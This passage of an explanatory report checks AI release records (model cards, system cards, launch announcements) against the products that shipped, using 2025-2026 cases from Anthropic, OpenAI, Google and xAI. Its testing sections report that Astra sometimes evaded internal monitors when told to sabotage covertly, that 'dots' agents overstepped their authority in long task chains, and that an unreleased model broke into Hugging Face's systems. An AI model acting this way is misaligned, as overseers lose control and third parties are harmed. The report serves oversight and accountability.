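# Model cards and launch announcements as records of AI releases: do they match what shipped?

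## What model cards, system cards and launch announcements record

A model card is a document in which the developer of an AI model states what the model is for, how it scored in tests and where it falls short. A system card is a longer document that also covers safety tests and the protections around the model. Developers of leading models usually publish one or the other (a "card", for short) alongside a launch announcement, the web post that presents the new model to the public. The announcement, the card, the release notes and any later amendments together form the release record. Customers choosing a model and officials concerned about one depend on this record because they can't look inside the company, so it matters whether the record describes the product that shipped.

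### From two pages to 319

The model card began as a short form. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that makers of electronic components supply datasheets with their parts, while there was no standard way to document a trained model. Face recognition had already shown the problems this could cause. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers only later measured how much worse such systems performed on darker-skinned women.

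"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The central part was the breakdown of results by group. A sample card for a smile detector showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

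A second sample card describes a classifier of toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 performed much more evenly. A card written for version 1 would have misdescribed version 5, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update the card with every release. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading results, so they also wanted outside audits.

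A model card describes one model, but many products contain several. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Procope, Cheema and colleagues set out the design in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*: a diagram of the components, a model card for each model, and a walkthrough of how the system handles one example input. They expected the cards to be hard to maintain, because engineers keep retraining or replacing the component models and someone then has to revise the card by hand. Meta suggested time stamps as a partial remedy.

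OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted the name "system card" for something closer to a safety report. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model, and much of it reports what more than 50 outside experts found when they probed GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. It compares an early version with minimal protections to the one OpenAI launched. Much of the discussion of risk concerns the early version, so anyone quoting a finding has to check which version it describes. Findings in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for an image generator, need a similar check because testers used the model both through ChatGPT and through the API (the interface for other companies' software). The protections sometimes differed between the two, so the results could differ as well.

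A card's title does not reliably indicate its contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats the model card as one part of a system card, but companies use their own conventions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google mostly model cards, and Microsoft "Transparency Notes". The level of detail varies even within one company. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, noted that Meta gave percentages for each source of training data in its LLaMA card but named no specific sources for LLaMA 2. A reader cannot tell whether such an omission reflects an executive's decision or a feature of the system.

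Developers also fill in the original model card form unevenly. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with ethical guidelines and found that developers stressed capability and reliability but neglected fairness, the concern that had prompted the form. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete in cards that volunteers and small teams post on sharing platforms.

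### How a frontier card of 2026 is organised

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, with one card for both models, the *System Card* (2026). The card opens with a change log, a summary and a table of contents, followed by nine chapters.

| Chapter | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 12–14 | Training data, versions tested, new safeguards, outside testers |
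| 2. RSP evaluations | 15–56 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risks from a misaligned model |
| 3. Cyber | 57–68 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; attempts to break the safeguards |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 69–86 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, bias, elections |
| 5. Agentic safety | 87–97 | Misuse of the model as an agent; hostile instructions planted in material it reads |
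| 6. Alignment assessment | 98–216 | Deception, reckless actions, awareness of being tested |
| 7. Model welfare assessment | 217–250 | The model's apparent preferences and emotional states |
| 8. Capabilities | 251–306 | Scores in coding, mathematics, vision, professional work, health and languages |
| 9. Appendix | 307–319 | Interview results and a list of websites blocked during one test |

"RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, which links levels of dangerous capability to required protections. The alignment chapter takes up more than a third of the document. Training data gets two paragraphs, and the tests for political bias, social bias and election integrity share five pages. The three-page introduction is probably the most useful part for someone comparing the card with the product, because Anthropic states there which versions it tested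 and what each safeguard does when it triggers.

Other developers organize their cards differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page that opens with seven points on the safety of the launch. Within four weeks of publication, OpenAI had added appendices on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. The card for one product may therefore be an appendix to the card for another.

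### Who writes each document, and for whom

The launch announcement is mainly for customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives benchmark results, praise from companies with early access, a description of the new safeguards, prices and a timetable for subscribers, and refers readers to the card for the full tests. The card suits more specialised readers, such as safety researchers, regulators and the risk staff of large customers. Release notes are short dated entries about changes to a product, useful mainly to programmers whose software depends on it.

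Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its models and assesses the overall danger. Anthropic says the system card describes one new model and how that model changes the latest Risk Report. The card may therefore contain only an update to the case for release that Anthropic made in the Risk Report, rather than the whole case.

Developers write their own model cards, system cards and launch announcements. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for the Fable and Mythos card itself, though outside testers also contributed, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

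### One set of weights, two products

Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. Later checkpoints can behave differently from earlier ones, so a test result from one may not hold for another. Anthropic's results come from the final checkpoints unless otherwise noted in the card.

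What users get depends on both the model's weights and its configuration. The configuration consists of the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), the tools the model can use, its reasoning effort, and its safeguards. Safeguards are protections the developer adds to a model or service, such as a filter that blocks or redirects certain requests.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version, and separate AI systems called classifiers screen its use for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggers, Anthropic's own apps fall back to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered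 it only through Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders of critical software.

The classifiers make a large difference where they apply. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company describes Mythos 5 as stronger in cybersecurity than any other model in the world. A hacking score for one therefore doesn't predict the other's, and for a buyer they are two products. On other tasks they should be nearly interchangeable. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the two models performed effectively alike.

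The names do not always make clear which configuration is meant. Anthropic planned to offer some biologists a third configuration, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. It calls this configuration Fable 5 in one passage of the announcement and Mythos 5 in another.

System prompts can matter as much as filters. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did, and addressed this largely by changing the system prompt of its own chat service. A business that builds on the API writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get that fix.

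A harness is the software and tools that testers wrap around a model. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness gave them extra help, but Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots. Reasoning effort is how much computation a model may use on an answer. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, one of its tests of professional work, and later corrected this to "high effort".

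### Five kinds of claim, and what counts as a match

A release record contains claims about what the model is, why the developer released it, how it was tested, what protections and limits it has, and who can use it and when. Each kind of claim needs its own definition of what it means to match what shipped.

A record matches the product's identity if the weights and configuration served under the product's name are the ones the developer described. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of Fable 5, so they must either trust Anthropic's statement that it is "the same underlying model" as Mythos 5 or infer this from its behaviour. The endpoint, the named address through which software reaches a model, is limited evidence of identity because a developer can change the model behind it without changing the name.

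Reasons for release are harder to verify. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It put extra biology classifiers on Fable 5 because it was still concerned. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and released it with stronger protections. A stated reason matches if the company's decision-makers acted on it and the decision follows from the company's own safety framework. Outsiders can compare a decision with a published framework, but they can seldom learn what the decision-makers told one another.

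A reported test result counts as a match if the developer ran the test with the product's checkpoint, harness, reasoning effort and safeguards, or disclosed any difference. A difference is not in itself a fault. OpenAI deliberately ran many of Astra's safety tests without safeguards to see how the model behaves unaided, so those figures are a poor guide to how it behaves in ChatGPT. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that tracks 101,843 results for 5,816 models, readers cannot reliably compare scores from model cards, leaderboards, papers and company blogs, or trace a headline figure to its evidence.

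A claim about protections matches what shipped if each safeguard acts on the stated requests, in the stated places and with the stated effect, and if the developer has left none out. The Fable announcement, for example, omits a classifier against frontier AI development that the card covers.

Claims about access are the easiest to test, because anyone with an account can try the product. They match what shipped if people in the named group can use it on the named date, at the named price and within the named limits. Fable 5 was "available everywhere today" on June 9, but the same announcement set a limit for subscribers, who had only until June 22 before they would have to pay for usage credits.

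### False when written, or out of date

A claim may not match the current product because it was wrong when published or because the product has since changed. To tell which, a reader has to compare the claim with the product as it was on the date of the claim. The reader also has to check whether the developer noted any later change.

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised the scores its card gave for Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The original scores were an honest mistake, but they were already wrong when OpenAI published them.

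The launch claim "Available everywhere today" failed in a different way, because it was true when Anthropic made it but later became outdated. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1. In November, the launch announcement still contained the original sentence, beneath banners about the suspension and the return.

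The product that came back was also slightly different. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic added a classifier to block it, warning that harmless coding requests would trigger it more often. The announced change affected the safeguards but not the shared weights, so the launch claim about identity still held. But the claim that safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions described the June 9 configuration and needed a new measurement after July 1.

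## Checking whether the released model has a card

Even a detailed card can leave out a model that the developer sells. To check, a reader can list every model name and mode on sale, including premium modes and cheaper versions, with the date each first became available outside the company. The reader then finds the card, notes its publication date and searches it for every name on the list. A card may cover a model in its title, in an appendix or in one sentence of the introduction.

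A release can have several start dates. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days". The card's publication date is best compared with the earliest start date, because outsiders can use or misuse the model from then on. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, the day it announced the model, so the card was on time for every group.

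A model's name can also mislead, because two versions may share it. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT subscribers, while users of Codex, its coding agent, stayed on the previous version. Both versions had the same name, and OpenAI labelled them "July" and "August" in the card. The list therefore needs a column for the product in which each model runs.

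### GPT-5.4: two models on sale, one in the card

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI put two versions of GPT-5.4 on sale, Thinking and Pro, and published a card the same day. The title and introduction of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mention only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, reported that they could find no public safety results for Pro at all. ("SOTA" means state of the art.)

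OpenAI sold Pro as a separate product, with its own API listing, a much higher price and published capability scores. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, Pro scored 89.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.0%. Customers could see how much more capable Pro was, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested the extra capability for safety risks.

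While testing another model, the critics accidentally ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. On questions about scientific figures, Pro did about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them. The critics looked for OpenAI's own safety results for Pro to compare and found none. GPT-5.2 Pro had gone on sale on December 11, 2025, and Opus 4.6 followed on February 5, 2026. Their best guess was that for about two months the strongest available model for some biology tasks with dangerous uses had no published safety tests.

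According to a later correction, the gap went back at least to o3-pro, a 2025 model, and other people had already noticed it. The correction also includes a concession that Pro was probably not a separate model. OpenAI describes the Pro modes of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the ordinary model with "parallel test time compute", and one commenter thought the system makes several attempts at a problem and selects the best.

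OpenAI had handled this more openly before. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-pro as the successor to o3-pro. OpenAI carried over most safety results from the ordinary model, but tested the Pro mode on biology because the ordinary model was close to the "High" danger threshold and the extra computation could raise its scores. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, again explains how the results apply to Pro.

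| Pro mode | On sale | Safety evidence for the Pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Named in the card; separate biology tests, other results carried over |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Critics found none |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Critics found none |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Named in the card; most results carried over, separate tests in certain cases |

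The critics' original title was too strong, since OpenAI had tested what was probably the same underlying model. But customers could not learn from the GPT-5.4 card's introduction whether Pro was the same model or whether OpenAI had tested it separately. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, had made a similar complaint about o3-pro. He said that if the company had skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, it should just say so.

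### Cards that came late or never

Several developers released models without a card in 2025. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) found no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 9, about two weeks after launch. A Google spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the safety report was "forthcoming" and that the company had tested the model before release. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental.

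Nolan and Kahn also noted that OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, weeks after launch. The card came out on the day OpenAI extended the tool from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones. OpenAI said it would not publish a separate card for GPT-4.1, which it first sold only through the API, because the model was "not a frontier model".

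xAI offered no reason at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed or would appear, and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

| Model | First usable | Card published | Developer's reason for the delay or absence |
|---|---|---|---|
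| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Experimental release |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | None given |

The delays of three to six weeks matter because people were using the models before the cards came out. After Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and changed the system prompt. It published the card about a month later, too late to warn anyone who had adopted the model at launch.

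### Whether the reasons hold up

Google's reason is weak, because it was already promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as its most capable model and said it had finished the safety tests. The "experimental" label might explain why the write-up wasn't ready, but it didn't change the risks to users. In 2023, Google had also pledged at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

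A card can also come out before a general release. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, 2026, when only a small group of trusted partners had access. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9 and covers all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card, at least under the White House pledge, which applied only to models that advanced the state of the art. It released o3, a stronger model, with a card two days later. But "not a frontier model" has a serious weakness as a safety argument, because a less capable model can be easier to misuse. GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest of OpenAI's three original GPT-6 models, yet OpenAI still treats it as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In tests using known ways around a model's refusals, run without the product's other safeguards,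 Luna resisted 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks and Astra 97.3%, a difference customers would want to know about before choosing the cheaper model.

"Same underlying model" is the most reasonable of the three excuses, but it holds up better for refusal tests than for capability tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request will probably also refuse it in Pro mode. Its capability results are less likely to carry over, because customers pay for Pro to get better results. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.4 card that its capability results were a lower bound and that a different harness could bring out more capability.

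For GPT-5.4, the practical danger was probably small. OpenAI already treated Thinking as "High" in biology and cybersecurity, and Mahajan and the co-author thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because of the filters on OpenAI's services. A better score from Pro would have mattered most if it had crossed a further threshold. For example, OpenAI had concluded that Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching "High" in AI self-improvement, but outsiders had no result showing how much closer Pro came.

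OpenAI later tested dots, the always-on agents built on Astra, separately even though the underlying model was the same. It gave them chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing. When OpenAI doubled the number of tasks in the middle of the chain from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for overstepping rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. OpenAI noted that similar situations can arise in long Codex sessions, so the problem is not unique to dots, but testers would miss it if they used only single short tasks.

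Outsiders can produce results where none exist. One commenter on the GPT-5.4 post suggested imitating Pro by running Thinking many times and asking a model to choose the best answer. Mahajan and a co-author proposed that a team of one to three people keep a set of existing tests ready and run it whenever a developer releases a major model without a substantial card. They expected cost to be the main obstacle.

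### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI now documents many models in appendices and addenda. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, 2026, the day it released both models. The card's title still names only Astra, so a reader who searches by title could wrongly conclude that Sol and Luna have no card. The date at the top is still September 3, and the date of the appendix appears in the change log.

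The appendix includes results on refusals, health, deception, biology and hacking, but it covers Luna in less depth than Sol. OpenAI left Luna out of its tests of how well a model can control its written reasoning, as it had done with comparable models before. It also skipped the tests for "Critical" biological capability, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the "High" level. That is a sensible reason, and OpenAI stated it, which it did not do for GPT-5.4 Pro.

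The appendix is hard to use on its own because OpenAI describes most of the tests in the main Astra text and refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards. Someone assessing Luna therefore needs both the Astra card and the GPT-5.6 card, which covers an earlier generation of models. OpenAI has since published October updates for Sol and Luna, an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber. Its *Deployment safety* page lists all of these, so it is a better place to start than a search for the model's name.

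Documents other than cards also sometimes cover only some models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found a public summary of training data for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page says no equivalent seems to exist for Sol or Terra.

For other developers, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns AI developers' model cards into trading cards, is a useful first check. Its 28 entries include Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (both September 2026), xAI's Grok 4.6 (August), and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (August). xAI seems to have improved since Grok 4. But the site gives only months, so it can't show whether a card came out on launch day. It also isn't meant to list every release, so a model's absence doesn't prove that it lacks a card.

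Chinese developers as a group have a much worse record. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and the result was available by launch in only nine of them. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

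The companies may have run tests privately. The count also goes back to 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere, and there is no matching figure for American companies, many of whose minor releases probably also lacked results at launch. Even so, because results were available at launch for only about 1% of releases, a buyer of a Chinese model should assume no results are available until a search finds some.

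### How the companies score on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to their products' effects on society. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Meta fell from 60 to 31 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

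Two sets of indicators are directly relevant to model cards. The first covers basic information about the model, such as its size, its components and the kinds of input it accepts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on this set. The second covers testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies report many test results but often explain too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. Overlap between training data and test questions can inflate scores, and no company adequately disclosed how much there was.

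The average score fell partly because the researchers changed the index's indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. But some companies also began disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores also depend on companies' effort. Those that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to do so fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic, xAI and four other companies themselves.

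The index is a guide to a company's habits, but it can't replace a search for the card. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists one flagship model per company, and by late 2026 those models were old: o3 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Grok 3 for xAI. OpenAI's score for o3 would not have shown that o3-pro had no card.

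## Finding the release decision and checking the announced rollout

After finding the card, the reader next looks for the release decision, meaning whether the developer offered or withheld the model and, if it was offered, to whom and on what conditions. Developers rarely set this out in one place, so the reader usually has to piece it together from the capability level the developer found, the rule in its safety framework that this level triggers, the protections it says satisfy the rule, the access terms, and who decided.

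GPT-6 Astra is a good case to practise on. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so the strictest rules in the company's framework applied. To reconstruct the release decision, a reader needs the framework, two posts from August 2026, the launch announcement and the model card.

### What OpenAI found

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated August 7, reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. By September 3, OpenAI had written in the card that Astra meets the Critical threshold. It also rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

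A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of the finding closely follows the first condition.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts later determined that this version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also built a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

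Outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra arguably falls just short of "many" well-defended systems. If OpenAI did rate the model too high, it erred on the side of caution, because a higher rating triggers stricter rules.

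### The rule, and whether OpenAI followed it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protections before the release of a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. For cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

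A critique of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to decide on a response while it was still building Astra.

On August 7, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for its latest models intended for release. At that point, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. These steps were also a response to a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into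 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how one reads "specified". OpenAI listed new security measures on the day it announced the finding, and work that met them could continue. The list counts as the specification on a generous reading, though an outsider can't tell from it how good the measures have to be. On August 18, 16 days before the launch, OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. A reader can confirm that OpenAI strengthened its protections but can't measure them against a Critical standard, because the 2025 framework doesn't contain one.

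It also helps to check which version of a framework a developer is using. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 version, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In the Astra card, OpenAI justifies the launch by saying that its own safeguards are sufficient. This is a stronger claim than pointing to a rival's release, and outsiders can at least partly test it.

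### The protections

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. A fast classifier passes conversations about cybersecurity or biology to a second model, which blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. The company can also restrict or ban accounts. This release also adds a monitor that can pause the conversation if Astra's written reasoning or actions suggest it is exceeding the user's instructions.

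The protections vary by product. OpenAI does not apply the new monitor to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for developers. For some requests through another interface, the Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically. A business that builds on the API should check which interface it uses before assuming that it has the protection.

There is decent evidence that the safeguards are hard to get around. Four private companies tried to break them and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help developing attacks. The company says it acted on these and is still testing the fixes.

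The record also contains evidence against relying too heavily on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. In one test, a monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt, but the system OpenAI actually uses did not always rate the problem as urgent enough to page the security team. The UK AI Security Institute did not have time to complete its own tests of how easily Astra can be monitored as an agent.

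### The access terms

Access terms specify who gets the model and which configuration they get. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access first, followed "over the coming days" by all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and by developers. Astra was off for Enterprise customers until an administrator turned it on.

The first organisations to get access to Astra had the full cyber safeguards. Under these, the model helps review and patch code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI promised less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme "in the coming weeks".

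In OpenAI's tests, switching Astra to Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders, raised the share of proof-of-concept tasks it completed from 2.4% to 92%, and the share of exercises imitating an attacker from 7.4% to 76.9%. Recording only that "defenders have access to Astra" would therefore omit the most important condition, which is the setting they use.

### Who decided, and what OpenAI left out

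OpenAI attributes the launch to "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient, and to a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. The framework describes this group as OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers supplied evidence for the decision, which OpenAI made itself.

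In the passage that records the decision, OpenAI does not name the decision-makers, give the date, or state what the advisory group recommended. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it said the group would assess the risk that remained after safeguards, but the passage includes no such assessment. OpenAI also does not explain there how leadership weighed the finding that Astra is harder to monitor.

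OpenAI also withholds the full Safeguards Report that leadership relied on, because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the technical parts secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the date of the decision or whether the advisory group attached conditions, since neither would help an attacker.

### Did Astra's rollout go as announced?

To check a rollout, a reader can list each promise in the announcement with its users, product and date, then look for evidence from outside the announcement. Astra's rollout mostly matched the announced dates. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote on September 4 that it had reached Plus. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud customers had access on September 8, five days after the announcement, which is a fair reading of "the coming days".

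Plus subscribers could not find Astra in the ordinary chat window. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* explains that their plan covered the model only in Codex and in Work, an agent for longer jobs. Individual subscribers needed a Pro plan to use it in Chat. The lowest Pro tier was $100 a month and allowed 50 Astra messages a week. OpenAI also called the model "GPT-6 Pro" in Chat, which made it harder to recognise.

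OpenAI's promise to "all" Plus users was therefore literally true but misleading, because subscribers had no reason to think that access to a ChatGPT model would exclude chatting with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rollout "messy". The company gave paying users one extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited, counting from September 3, even though it had never promised Plus users access on that date.

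The gap in Chat was still there on October 7. According to that day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus users get GPT-6 Sol in Chat, and Astra remains reserved for the Pro reasoning option.

The release notes don't show clearly when access widened. The September 3 entry describes Astra as "not yet generally available", and no later entry through October 30 announces general availability. The first sign of wider access is a September 9 entry about voice conversations, which mentions in passing that they can now use Astra. The looser safeguards for defenders are just as hard to date. A September 29 entry refers to "Daybreak Blue models" in a security product but does not specify whether Astra is one of them.

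Saving a copy of the announcement on launch day helps because the text can change. Willison (2026) quoted the access terms in *GPT‑6 Astra* on September 3, when they listed OpenAI's API and AWS. By September 5, the same sentence in the announcement also listed Microsoft Azure. A reader who saw only the later version would think OpenAI had promised Azure from the start.

The purpose of the first stage is unclear. The Critical rating is an obvious reason for caution, but Notebookcheck reports that a spokesperson also pointed to computing capacity. If Plus users began to get access after one day, OpenAI can't have learned much about safety from the first organisations. The short delay probably did more to manage demand.

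### Five rollouts compared

Astra's rollout was untidy, but other plans in 2026 changed much more.

| Release | Access and dates announced | What happened | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Withheld from general release | Anthropic released another Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public on June 9 | Launch announcement for Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 9) | Fable 5 "available everywhere today"; Mythos 5 for vetted defenders only | Anthropic suspended both on June 12; Fable 5 returned on July 1 | Banners on the launch announcement and a separate post |
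| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, June 26) | Trusted partners first, after a request from the US government | General release followed in July | Separate cards dated June 26 and July 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 3) | Limited organisations first, then ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and developers "over the coming days" | Plus users got it in Work and Codex but not in Chat | Help pages and Altman's apology; no dated entry in the release notes |
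| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, planned for October) | Planned for ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI cancelled the release | Press reports of September 28 |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and later released a different model of the same class with added safeguards. The release was consistent with what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview, but a reader who remembers only that it held back "Mythos" could easily think it had changed its mind. Any note about a release decision needs to include the exact model name and the safeguards.

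The Fable suspension was the most disruptive of the five. It followed the US export controls of June 12, began about three days after launch, and lasted past June 22, when subscribers' included access was due to end.

GPT-5.6 was released in stages, with separate cards for the preview and the general release, so readers can tell which card applied to which group. 9to5Mac noted that Astra's limited start followed a similar pattern, but OpenAI used one card for both of Astra's stages, so readers have to work out the dates themselves.

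### Which departures the developers could have avoided

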